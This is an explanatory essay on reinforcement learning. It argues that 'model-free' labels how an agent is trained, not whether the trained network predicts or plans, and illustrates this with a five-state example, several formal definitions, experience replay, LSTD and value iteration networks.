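# Why "model-free" names a learning algorithm and not what the trained network computes

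## Learning to act with and without a model of the environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. The agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, acts in an environment and receives numbers that score the results. It adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of those numbers over time. Nobody shows it the right actions, so it has to find good ones by trying.

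A model-based learning algorithm improves an agent's behaviour using a model of the environment, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. A model-free algorithm improves behaviour directly from experience, without such a model. Both labels describe how training works. The claim that a neural network trained by a model-free algorithm cannot predict future events or plan is separate and needs its own evidence, though people often read it into the term "model-free".

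### An environment with five states

The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn in a small environment. The agent starts in S, where it can go left to L or right to R. The only move from L leads to X, and the only move from R leads to Y. X and Y are terminal, so the episode ends there. Entering X gives a reward of 10, entering Y gives a reward of 1, and the other moves give no reward.

A *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is something it can do there. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the position of a self-driving car and the health of a patient as examples of states, and the choice of a medication as an example of an action. The *transition function* P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the five-state environment, every transition probability is 0 or 1. For example, going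 left from S always leads to L. A drug given to a patient could lead to many different next states, and each would have its own probability.

The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step. The *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Here γ is 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, which is ten steps here.

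A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a transition function, rewards and a discount. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Real agents often see less than the full state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a more general setting, in which the agent receives observations from the environment and uses each one to update an internal state. The Markov decision process is the special case in which each observation reveals the full state.

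A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions or to action probabilities. The *value function* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from a state when the agent follows that policy. A *Q-value* is the same quantity with the first action fixed:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^{2} r_3 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s,\ \text{first action } a\right]$$

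Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. After the first move the agent follows the policy π.

Going left from S gives no immediate reward and a reward of 10 one step later, so Q(S,left) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going right gives Q(S,right) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability at S has a value of 4.95 there, and a policy that always goes left has a value of 9, the highest possible.

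Unlike state values, Q-values let an agent choose an action without knowing which state it leads to. An agent that knows L is worth 10 and R is worth 1 cannot choose the better action at S unless it also knows which action leads to L. An agent that has the Q-values of both actions can pick the action with the larger value.

### With a model in hand

Suppose first that the agent has the transition function and the rewards. The best achievable Q-values then satisfy an equation that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

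$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. *Value iteration* starts with a table of zeros, uses it to compute the right-hand side of the equation for every state and action, writes the results into a new table, and repeats with the new table. On the five states, the first sweep writes 10 for the move out of L and 1 for the move out of R, and leaves both entries for S at zero. The second sweep changes the entries for S to 9 and 0.9, and the third changes nothing.

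Bigger environments, especially those with loops, take more sweeps. Chen and colleagues prove the standard guarantee that each sweep reduces the largest error in the table to at most γ times its previous size, where γ is the discount. With a discount of 0.9, 44 sweeps bring the error below 1% of its initial size, regardless of the number of states.

The agent takes no actions during this calculation. In practice, a model-based algorithm isn't given the transition function, so it usually estimates it from data. In the simplest case, it counts how often action a in state s led to each next state, turns the counts into frequencies, and then plans as if the estimate were correct.

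### Learning straight from experience

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, starts from the same Bellman equation and gets rid of the sum over next states. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, lands in s′, and changes one entry of its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. The bracket is the difference between the table's old prediction and a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value the table already gives to the next state. *Temporal-difference learning* moves a prediction towards the next observed signal plus the discounted next prediction, and Q-learning is one form of it.

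The algorithm still averages over next states, using samples from the environment. If an action leads to one state 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, repeated visits will feed the two outcomes into the table in about those proportions, and small updates will average them.

The algorithm stores a table with one number for each pair of state and action. Each update uses one transition (s, a, r, s′) and the table's current entries for s and s′. The algorithm then discards s′, so the table doesn't record that going right from S leads to R.

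The table starts at zero, and α can be 1 because nothing in this environment is random. On the first trip to the left, the move from S to L leaves Q(S,left) at zero because L's entry is still zero. The move from L to X then sets L's entry to 10. On the second trip, the agent uses that 10 to set Q(S,left) = 9. Two trips to the right give Q(S,right) = 0.9 in the same way, since value moves back one link per trip. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the optimal Q-values in any finite environment of this kind. Q-learning thus reaches the same values that value iteration computes from P, without estimating P.

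Policy-gradient methods take a different route and adjust the policy itself. The policy is a function with parameters θ, which may be the weights of a neural network, and it gives a probability π(a|s) to each action. The agent plays an episode, and for each step t of that episode the algorithm applies

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

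G is the *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards from step t to the end. The *baseline* b(s) estimates the return the agent typically gets from that state, and is often a value function learned alongside the policy. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. An action therefore becomes more likely if it turned out better than the baseline and less likely if it turned out worse.

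With the coin-tossing policy at S and a baseline of 4.95, a trip to the left returns 9, so the multiplier is +4.05 and left becomes more probable. A trip to the right returns 0.9, so the multiplier is −4.05 and right becomes less probable, which also shifts the policy towards left.

This update does not use the transition function either. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms in that sum do not contain θ, so their gradient with respect to θ is zero. The transition probabilities affect which episodes the agent learns from, but the algorithm does not use their values. Subtracting the baseline b(s) reduces the noise in the update without changing its average, because action probabilities always sum to one and the expected gradient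 of the log-probability is therefore zero.

A policy-gradient update uses the states, actions and rewards of the episode and the policy's action probabilities. The algorithm stores the policy parameters θ and any baseline parameters. This version is called REINFORCE with baseline. Proximal policy optimisation builds on the same idea, and Murphy covers it both as a general method and as a way of training large language models.

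### When the reward at Y changes

The two families differ most clearly when the environment changes somewhere the agent does not pass through before making its decision. Suppose the Q-learning agent has finished learning, with Q(S,left) = 9 and Q(S,right) = 0.9. Y's reward then rises from 1 to 20. The agent encounters this change only in a few episodes that start in R, from which it moves to Y and collects the 20.

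The entry for R climbs to 20. Q(S,right) stays at 0.9, because a Q-learning update changes only the entry for the state and action the agent has just experienced, and the agent has not been back to S. When it does start from S again it compares 9 with 0.9 and goes left. It will keep going left until it happens to explore. An agent that picks a random action one time in ten goes right from S on about 5% of its visits. The first such visit produces a target of 0.9 × 20 = 18. With a step size of 1 the entry jumps to 18 immediately, but with a more usual 0.1 it moves only to 2.61, and the agent needs seven trips to the right before that entry passes 9. That is about 140 episodes on average. (All of this assumes the plain one-step algorithm, with no stock of old transitions to learn from again.)

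A second agent has a one-step model that records the next state and reward for each of the four available moves. After its experience at R, it updates one entry to show that the move from R leads to Y with a reward of 20. The first time it returns to S, it combines this entry with the one for going right, which leads to R with no reward, and calculates that going right is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Going left is still worth 9, so the agent goes right, although it has never gone from S to Y and received 20.

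Psychologists run a similar test on rats. They make a rat like a food less while keeping the rat away from the lever that delivers it, then check whether the rat presses the lever less. If it does so immediately, many psychologists infer that the rat had linked the lever to the food.

The model helps only to the extent that it is accurate. If nobody had started the second agent in R, its record would still show a reward of 1 at Y, so it would compute 0.9 for going right and keep going left, like the first agent.

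### Planning at the moment of choice, and planning beforehand

At S, the second agent used *decision-time planning*, which means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of possible actions while the agent is running. Chess programs do this on a much larger scale when they search through lines of play before each move. A *reactive policy* instead maps its input to an action without computing the consequences of alternatives. Choosing the action with the highest value in a finished Q-table is reactive, even though that value is an estimate of future reward.

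A model-based algorithm does not have to plan at decision time. Murphy separates methods that plan at decision time from methods that plan in the background, and he puts Dyna in the second group. Dyna is a family of designs that Sutton describes in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. They combine trial-and-error learning with planning in one process that alternates between the world and a learned forward model. On the five states, a Dyna agent could take the remembered transition from S to R, apply the ordinary Q-learning update to it, and write 18 into Q(S,right) before returning to S. Once there, it would act reactively by reading the table.

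A model of the environment can take far more memory than a table of action values. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a Q-table holds 10,000 numbers, while a full table of transition probabilities holds 10 million. Chen and colleagues list this memory saving as an advantage of model-free methods, along with their use when a model is hard to build. They count reuse as an advantage of model-based methods, since an agent can apply a model it has already learned to a new task without new data.

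They also compare how much data the two families need when states and actions are finite and the algorithm uses tables. Researchers have proved that model-based algorithms can reach the statistical optimum in all three standard settings, where the learner queries a simulator, interacts live, or works from a fixed dataset. Many classical model-free methods, including standard versions of Q-learning, fall short of it in some regimes. They write that it is an open question whether a model-free method can match the optimum in every regime and still use less memory than model-based methods.

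We could conclude that the Q-learning agent had no way to work out the 18 because it stored only a table of values, with a separate number for each state and action. If a neural network replaces the table, it computes the values from shared weights and internal activations, so we can no longer tell from the form of the update what information the trained system holds.

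## What researchers mean by a model-free algorithm

Researchers agree that tabular Q-learning is model-free, and that an algorithm is model-based if it estimates the transition function and then plans with the estimate. For the cases in between, they use at least three definitions, which classify some familiar algorithms differently.

### Learning without an explicit model

Under the textbook definition, an algorithm is model-free if its method of learning does not use a model. A model here is anything the agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions, so a model does not have to list probabilities. For example, a program that simulates rolling twelve dice is a model of the dice, even if its code does not include the probability of rolling a total of 40.

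Theorists use similar wording. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes model-free algorithms as learning "without explicitly modeling the environment", and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes them as avoiding explicit model estimation.

In both descriptions, "explicit" refers to a separate component that someone built to predict next states and rewards. A model-free algorithm lacks that component, but its value function or policy may still contain information about the environment's dynamics as a by-product of learning to get reward. Belomestny and colleagues write that a reinforcement learning agent must learn about the unknown dynamics "either directly or implicitly".

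An algorithm can also be model-free about only part of its environment. For example, a program can learn tic-tac-toe by keeping an estimate of its chance of winning from each board position. To choose a move, it looks at the boards its legal moves would produce and picks the one with the highest estimate. It has a model of its own moves, because it knows what board each one will produce, but it has no model of the opponent, whose replies affect the estimates only through the games the program has played.

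### Counting the memory

A theorem about model-free algorithms needs a more precise definition. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl et al., 2006) acknowledges that a hard and fast rule is difficult to articulate, but offers the intuition that model-based algorithms generally retain some transition information during learning, while model-free ones keep only information about values. Instead of formalising this intuition, the paper adopts a definition it calls "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive". A learning algorithm is model-free if its memory use is always o(S²A), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

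The full table of transition probabilities has S²A entries. The notation o(S²A) means that the algorithm's memory becomes a negligible fraction of that number as the environment grows. A Q-table meets this condition because it has only SA entries. The definition therefore concerns how an algorithm's memory grows with the environment, so we can't apply it to a single program running on the five-state environment, where each memory requirement is a fixed number.

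Strehl and Li wanted the definition to state a result about their own algorithm, Delayed Q-learning. For each pair of state and action, the algorithm keeps a Q-value estimate, a running sum, a counter, a time stamp, and a flag for whether to keep trying to update the estimate. Every estimate starts at 1/(1−γ), the highest value possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent keeps trying an action until the evidence brings its estimate down. Once the algorithm has collected a fixed number of samples for a pair, it replaces the estimate with their average plus a small bonus, if this lowers the estimate by enough. It adds each sample to the running sum as a reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and keeps no record of which state that was.

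"PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" proves that the number of steps on which Delayed Q-learning acts noticeably worse than optimally grows in proportion to SA, the number of states times the number of actions, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy and discount. The best earlier guarantee grew with S²A, and all earlier algorithms with guarantees of this kind built a model and solved it. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, Delayed Q-learning stores about 50,000 numbers, while a transition table stores 10 million.

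Jin and colleagues make the same comparison for episodes of H steps in which the transition function may differ from step to step. The model-based algorithms need memory proportional to S²AH, and the model-free ones need SAH. They measure performance by *regret*, the total reward an agent misses compared with an optimal policy. They add a bonus to Q-learning that favours actions the agent has tried less often, and prove that its regret over a long run is within a factor of √H of the best possible regret, which model-based algorithms achieve. For ten-step episodes that factor is about 3.2. Q-learning that explores only by picking a random action now and then can need exponentially many episodes.

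Chen and colleagues still use the memory definition in their 2026 monograph and cite it as the convention in reinforcement learning theory. They call an algorithm model-free if it needs substantially less memory than the full model would, "irrespective of the number of samples collected". That condition excludes algorithms that log every transition, because the log is small early in training but eventually outgrows any fixed limit.

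This definition gives some odd results. The second agent in the five-state environment recorded one next state and one reward for each move, and it planned with that record. In a deterministic environment of any size, such a record takes two numbers per state-action pair, or 2SA in total, which is far below S²A. The agent is therefore model-free under the definition, although it plans with an explicit model. Conversely, successor representations can take as much memory as the transition table, although an algorithm can learn them without estimating the transition function.

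The definition stops being useful when the state is a camera image. There are more possible images than any computer could list, so every neural network has far fewer parameters than S²A. Even a network trained only to predict the next image would count as model-free. In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) argue more generally that a definition designed for tables offers little insight into algorithms that use function approximation, and they propose another.

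### Restricting what the learner can see

The proposal of Sun and colleagues concerns information. Take a set G of functions, each of which assigns a number to every pair of observation and action. The set could contain candidate Q-functions, candidate policies, or both. For an observation x, collect the outputs of every function in the set for every action:

$$\Phi_{\mathcal G}(x) = \big[\,g(x,a)\,\big]_{g\in\mathcal G,\; a\in\mathcal A}$$

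An algorithm is *model-free using G* if, throughout its execution, it accesses x only through this list of numbers. It has no direct access to the image, like someone who must judge a photograph from the scores a fixed panel of critics gave it.

Q-learning and policy-gradient methods fit the definition even though both compute gradients with respect to a network's parameters. Sun and colleagues point out that a learner can recover such a gradient from outputs alone. It compares the function's output when one parameter is nudged up to its output when the same parameter is nudged down, and both nudged functions belong to the class. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the definition excludes some algorithms usually considered model-free, including ones that estimate how often a policy visits each state and action.

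Here the label "model-free" applies to an algorithm together with a function class. The same update rule can have too little information with one class and all the information it needs with another.

Under this definition, model-based algorithms can provably need far fewer episodes than model-free ones. For every episode length H, the proof uses a set of at most 2^H environments that share one reward function. A model-based algorithm that starts with this set as its candidate models finds a near-optimal policy in a number of episodes polynomial in H. Any model-free algorithm that starts with the optimal Q-functions and policies of the same environments needs a number of episodes that grows like 2^H. With substantially fewer, it has at least a one-third chance, in some environment in the set, of ending up with a policy more than 0.5 below the optimum, where the highest possible total reward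 is 1.

The environments in the proof work like combination locks. The state is a row of d digits, all zero at the start. At each of the first d steps, the agent chooses −1 or +1, and the environment writes the choice into the next digit. It then compares the row with a hidden code and changes every wrong digit to 2. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the final row contains no 2, and 0 otherwise. The family has one environment for each possible code, so 20 digits give 1,048,576 environments.

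A learner that receives the final row and is given the rules of the locks can finish in two episodes. It enters any code, checks which digits became 2, and flips those, since each digit has only two settings. (The algorithm that Sun and colleagues analyse is more general and slower, but still polynomial.) Suppose instead that the learner receives the row only through the 1,048,576 optimal Q-functions, one for each possible code. At the final row, every one of these functions equals the reward, which is 1 if the lock opened and 0 if it did not, however many digits were wrong. Before the final step the functions differ, but their outputs depend only on the digits entered so far, which the learner chose itself. The learner therefore finds out only whether the lock opened, so it has to try the codes one at a time, which takes about half a million attempts on average.

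Sun and colleagues prove this by constructing a second family of locks in which a single mistake turns every digit into 2. No algorithm can open these locks quickly. The model-free learner receives the same numbers from both families, so it cannot open the original locks quickly either.

Both learners need *realizability*, which means that the set of candidates contains the truth. For the model-based learner, the truth is the environment's transition function and rewards. For the model-free learner, it is the optimal Q-function and the optimal policy. The model-based condition is stronger, because a correct model determines the optimal Q-values but the optimal Q-values do not determine the model. If going left from S led to either of two states, each worth 10, then Q(S,left) would be 9 whatever the probabilities of the two were. Sun and colleagues argue that model-based methods need stronger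 function approximation but can be exponentially more efficient with data. In practice, a robot designer might reasonably hope to approximate a good value function but have no hope of writing down a set of models that contains the real world.

The gap also depends on the choice of G. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues enlarge the class by adding the Q-functions for extra reward rules, such as one that gives a reward of 1 unless the seventh digit is 2. The outputs of these functions on the final row reveal every digit, so the learner can open the lock after a constant number of episodes while still being model-free by the definition. They argue that the smaller class is the natural one for the comparison because it is the smallest guaranteed to contain the right answer.

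I would expect a large neural network to be closer to the enlarged class.

For each pixel of an image, some setting of the network's weights makes its output roughly copy that pixel, so the outputs over all settings would usually identify the whole image. The definition therefore restricts very little for such a network.

Sun and colleagues call an algorithm model-free if it uses a state only through the outputs that a given class of functions produces for that state. They show that this definition restricts nothing for tables. The usual class for a table contains every function of state and action, including, for each state, the function that equals 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, so the list of outputs always identifies the state. An agent that counts transitions and plans with the counts therefore qualifies as model-free using that class. This fits the result of Jin and colleagues,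 who worked with tables and found only a modest gap in data efficiency between model-free and model-based algorithms.

### Replay as a model

The plain Q-learning agent uses each transition once and discards it. Most deep reinforcement learning systems that learn Q-values instead keep past transitions in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly, a technique called *experience replay*. DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games from the screen, works this way, and Jin and colleagues list it among the model-free algorithms.

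van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that a replay buffer has much in common with a model. They call the boundary between the two families "not fully unambiguous" and write one generic algorithm that covers both. The agent takes some real steps, and uses them to update a model and possibly its values. It then takes P planning steps, in each of which it asks the model for a transition and learns from that as if it had happened. If P is zero, the algorithm is model-free. DQN fits the template if "update the model" means storing a transition and "ask the model" means drawing one from the buffer. They acknowledge that this stretches the word "model".

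They define planning as using more computation, without more data, to improve predictions or behaviour. Replay meets that definition, and it changes the outcome in the five-state environment when Y's reward rises from 1 to 20. Suppose the buffer still holds the two early trips to the right, and the agent then has three episodes that start in R. The buffer now contains five moves from R to Y, two with a reward of 1 and three with a reward of 20. If the agent replays the buffer many times with a small step size, the entry for R settles near the average, 12.4. Replaying the old move from S to R then moves Q(S,right) towards 0.9 × 12.4 = 11.16. That is more than 9, so the agent goes right the next time it starts in S, even though it has never gone from S to the new reward. After only one episode starting in R, the average would have been 7.33 and the agent would still have gone left.

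An agent that built a model by averaging the rewards it had seen for each move would also calculate 11.16. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if a model perfectly matches the observed transitions and the agent queries it only at states it has observed, it produces the same updates as replay. They therefore expected an imperfect learned model to do no better than replay when used only in that way. In a small grid world, Q-learning with replay and a Dyna agent with a neural-network model improved similarly as the number of updates per real step increased. On Atari games, Rainbow DQN, which uses replay, outperformed an agent that learned a network model of the screen, and it used less experience and less computation.

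A replay buffer is still a poor substitute for a model when the agent needs to predict the result of an untried action in an unfamiliar state, because the buffer holds only the actions the agent took and the states it visited. To show what a model adds, van Hasselt and colleagues had an agent in a grid of four connected rooms learn a table of transitions and use it to search forward from its current state before each move. Deeper search led to better behaviour.

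The three definitions classify table-based algorithms as follows. The last column assumes that G contains every function of state and action.

| Algorithm | By method | By memory | By access to observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | Model-free | Model-free | Model-free |
| Counting transitions, then planning | Model-based | Model-based | Model-free |
| Recording one next state and reward per move, then planning | Model-based | Model-free | Model-free |
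| Q-learning that stores and replays every transition | Usually model-free | Not model-free, since the log keeps growing | Model-free |

### When value learning and model learning give the same answer

In one setting, learning values directly and learning a model lead to exactly the same value function. The policy is fixed, and the task is only to predict its values. Each state has a vector x of k features, and its predicted value is the weighted sum xᵀw. The rows of a matrix X hold the features of the visited states, the rows of X′ hold the features of the states that followed them, and a vector r holds the rewards.

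Least-squares temporal-difference learning, or LSTD, looks for weights at which the temporal-difference errors, multiplied by each feature and added up over the data, come to zero:

$$X^{\top}\big(r + \gamma X'w - Xw\big) = 0$$

No step of this method predicts a next state. The alternative is to build a linear model. One least-squares fit predicts the next features and another predicts the reward:

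$$F = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}X', \qquad \rho = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}r$$

In this model, the value weights must satisfy w = ρ + γFw, because a state's value is its predicted reward plus the discounted value of its predicted successor. Multiplying both sides by XᵀX gives XᵀXw = Xᵀr + γXᵀX′w, which is the LSTD equation rearranged. If the matrices are invertible, both methods give the same w. Van Hasselt and colleagues credit this result to a 2008 paper by Parr and colleagues.

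The coin-tossing policy in the five-state environment is a simple check. If S, L and R have one feature each and the data contain as many trips to the left as to the right, the model predicts a half-and-half mixture of L and R after S, so S is worth 0.9 × (5 + 0.5) = 4.95. LSTD sets the summed errors at S to zero and also gets 4.95.

LSTD keeps a k × k matrix while it runs, which is as large as F, so one could object that it stores a model under another name. Replay weakens that objection. Van Hasselt and colleagues also report that van Seijen and Sutton showed in 2015 that replaying the data exhaustively with ordinary linear temporal-difference updates is equivalent to one pass of LSTD. The replaying algorithm stores transitions and a weight vector and computes neither F nor the LSTD matrix, but it still reaches the solution of the model that the data implicitly define.

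These equivalences hold for linear prediction. Van Hasselt and colleagues caution that they do not extend straightforwardly to nonlinear functions such as neural networks, or to control, where the agent also improves its policy. A deep Q-network is nonlinear and learns to control, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Someone given only the finished w could not tell which method had produced it. The same is true of the Q-table with 9 and 0.9 in the entries for S, which both value iteration and Q-learning produce. The definition by method concerns the information used in each update. The memory definition concerns what the algorithm stores while it runs, and Sun and colleagues' definition concerns how it reads observations while it runs. All three definitions describe learning, not the function it produces or what that function computes between receiving an input and choosing an action.

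The memory definition does limit the result indirectly, because a learner with room for only SA numbers cannot output an arbitrary table of S²A transition probabilities. But most environments of interest have structure. The 20-digit lock has more than a million reachable states, yet by the count that Sun and colleagues use, at most 14,080 numbers describe its transitions. With structure like this, a memory limit far below S²A leaves room for a complete description of the dynamics.

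### The neuroscientists' usage

In psychology and neuroscience, "model-free" usually describes how an animal evaluates its options at the moment of choice. In a model-free choice, the animal relies on *cached* values, numbers that summarise the past rewards from each action. In a model-based choice, it works out what each action would lead to and how good that outcome is now. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an influential theory in which a model-free and a model-based system in the brain compete to control behaviour.

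The test with the rat and the lever shows why the contrast appealed to psychologists. After moderate training, rats tend to press the lever less once experimenters make the food unpleasant, which psychologists call goal-directed behaviour. After much longer training, they often keep pressing, which psychologists call habitual behaviour. The habitual rat resembles the Q-learning agent that kept going left after Y's reward had risen, because both act on a value learned before the change.

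Recordings from dopamine neurons strengthened the link with reinforcement learning. Many of these neurons fire in a burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward. Once a signal reliably precedes the reward, the burst moves to the signal, and if the reward then doesn't arrive, firing drops below its normal level. The error term in temporal-difference learning behaves similarly. In 1996, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski proposed that the neurons broadcast an error of this kind, which would let the brain learn cached values without a model.

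The two usages agree for an agent with a Q-table, because its learning algorithm has no model and it chooses by looking up a stored number. Dyna's learning algorithm is model-based, but its choice at S is model-free in the neuroscientists' sense because it looks up the answer in a table. Conversely, some recurrent networks trained by model-free algorithms behave as model-based on the tasks neuroscientists use.

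When neuroscientists call a choice model-free, they are making a claim about the computation behind it, and experiments can provide evidence against that claim. An engineer who calls proximal policy optimisation model-free is describing how the system is trained, which anyone can confirm by reading the code. A reader who learned the term from neuroscience has good reason to take the engineer's statement as a claim about how the trained system makes decisions.

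Even in neuroscience, inferring computation from behaviour takes care. An animal that adjusts at once to a change in the value of food may have worked out the consequences when it saw the lever, or it may have updated its cached values beforehand, as the replaying agent did between its last episode in R and its return to S.

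## Why the label does not carry over to the trained network

As engineers use the term, "model-free" means only that the training algorithm did not estimate or query an explicit model of the environment. Whether someone could recover the environment's transition function from the trained policy is a separate question, and so is whether the policy, when it runs, predicts the consequences of possible actions and chooses by comparing them.

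### Why one answer was enough for a table

For an agent with a Q-table, the answer to all three questions is usually no. One-step Q-learning does not estimate or query a model. The finished table also leaves the transition function almost entirely undetermined. Even someone who knew every reward could write only one Bellman equation for each state-action pair, so 1,000 states and 10 actions would give 10,000 equations for 9.99 million unknown probabilities. The agent acts by looking up values in the table and does not compute the consequences of its actions.

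A Q-table can reveal more about the dynamics when the environment is small and deterministic. In the five-state environment, someone who knows that the moves out of S are deterministic and carry no reward can divide Q(S,left) = 9 by the discount of 0.9 and get 10. L is the only state worth 10, so going left must lead to L. The agent doesn't do this calculation when it chooses an action, so a person could recover part of the dynamics from an agent that makes no use of them.

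The trained agent consists only of a table of S × A numbers and a rule for looking them up, so it does no other computation. Anyone who learns the term "model-free" from this example can easily take it to describe the agent.

### What the loss leaves open

A deep Q-network replaces the table with a function Q_θ, which computes the values from an input such as a screen image. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

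$$L(\theta) = \Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\Big)^2$$

where θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights. The bracket holds the same error that updates a table. It depends on the network only through its outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, even if one has memorised its answers and the other works them out. Policy-gradient methods leave the same freedom, since they use only the probabilities that the policy gives to actions and the gradients of those probabilities. As Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, point out, most of the leading algorithms at the time required only that the policy be differentiable.

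Suppose the five-state environment is changed so that a display at S shows the rewards at X and Y for the current episode, each a whole number from 1 to 20. There are 400 possible displays. One network could learn a separate pair of Q-values for each display. Another could multiply the number for X by 0.9 to get the value of going left, and the number for Y by 0.9 to get the value of going right. If both train on the same 100 displays until their errors are zero, they have the same loss. The difference between them matters on the other 300 displays, where only the network that multiplies is sure to be right.

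That network computes the result of each action and compares the results, which is decision-time planning on a tiny scale. One could equally call it multiplication by a constant, and on a problem this small the two descriptions are equivalent. On a larger map with obstacles, the network would need many steps of calculation to compute what each move leads to, and whether it plans would become a substantive question.

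The architecture, the training data and the optimiser, rather than the loss, determine which of the two networks training will produce. A designer can therefore build a network suited to planning and train it with a model-free algorithm, as Tamar and colleagues did.

### A planner inside a model-free policy

Tamar and colleagues start with a grid that has a goal and randomly placed obstacles. The agent sees an image of the whole map, knows its own position, and has to reach the goal without hitting an obstacle. They describe standard networks for such tasks as "inherently *reactive*" because those networks lack an explicit planning computation. They accept that a reactive policy could in principle learn the right move for every map, given a rich enough network and enough training data, but argue that this is often impractical.

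A value iteration network carries out an approximate version of value iteration in its own layers. It starts with a small convolutional network that turns the image of the map into a reward map R̄, with one number per cell. The network has to learn to give goals high numbers and obstacles low ones.

The next layer is a convolution. A convolution computes each output cell as a weighted sum over a small patch of input cells, and it uses the same weights everywhere on the grid. This one has a separate channel, with its own weights, for each of several internal actions a:

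$$\bar Q_a(i,j) = \sum_{(m,n)} \Big[ W^R_a(m,n)\,\bar R(i+m,j+n) + W^V_a(m,n)\,\bar V(i+m,j+n) \Big]$$

The sum runs over the 3 × 3 patch of cells around (i,j), and the value map V̄ starts at zero. The update has the form of the Bellman equation, with the weights W^V in place of the discounted transition probabilities. For example, a channel with a weight of 0.9 on the cell to the right and zeros elsewhere represents an action that always moves one cell right, with a discount of 0.9.

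The network then takes the maximum over the channels at each cell,

$$\bar V(i,j) = \max_a \bar Q_a(i,j)$$

which is the "best action" step of value iteration. It stacks the new value map with the reward map, feeds both back into the same convolution, and repeats the cycle K times. Each pass carries information one cell further, so a goal 12 cells away has no effect on the values at the agent's position until the twelfth pass. Tamar and colleagues used 10 passes for 8 × 8 grids, 20 for 16 × 16 grids and 36 for 28 × 28 grids.

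After the last pass, the network takes the Q̄ values at the agent's position, and a final layer converts them to action probabilities. In the main experiments, the convolution inside the loop has ten channels, each with nine weights for rewards and nine for values, for a total of 180 weights. A full transition table for a 16 × 16 grid with eight moves would have 524,288 entries. The convolution needs far fewer weights because moves are assumed to work the same way everywhere on the grid.

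Every step is differentiable, or close enough for gradient descent, so training can use an error in the final action probabilities to adjust the convolution weights, the reward map and everything else. Training never compares the convolution's weights with observed transitions. Tamar and colleagues contrast this with model-based reinforcement learning, which fits a dynamics model to observations and then solves it. They write that their network "can be trained model free" because it is just another policy network.

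*Value Iteration Networks* reports a test using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other move. Training began with goals one step away and moved to longer paths as the agent improved. On maps that neither network had seen in training, the value iteration network reached the goal on 90.9% of 8 × 8 maps, against 86.9% for an ordinary convolutional network. On 16 × 16 maps the figures were 82.5% and 33.1%, although the ordinary network had twice as many training iterations.

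The main experiments used imitation learning instead, in which the network learns to copy moves from shortest paths computed by a planning program. On 28 × 28 maps, the value iteration network succeeded 97% of the time and an ordinary convolutional network 74.2%. The two were much closer at predicting individual moves, with average errors of 0.11 and 0.13. A single wrong move can make a whole path fail, and the value iteration network tended to make its mistakes where they mattered less.

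A network with a built-in planning structure may not use it to plan. Tamar and colleagues describe their module as capable of approximate value iteration, but training could in principle produce weights that compute something else. They therefore plotted the reward and value maps the network had learned. The reward map was strongly negative at obstacles, positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else, and the values rose towards the goal along routes around the obstacles. This is good evidence that the trained network was planning.

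However, the network's internal model of the grid is inaccurate. Because the convolution uses the same weights at every cell, its transitions are the same next to a wall as in the open, so the network can't represent that a wall blocks a move. It makes up for this by giving obstacles such a low reward that the plan goes around them. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) traces a weakness to this design. The network doesn't learn to rule out forbidden moves completely, and in the paper's experiments it often got stuck at a cell whose value was higher than that of its neighbours.

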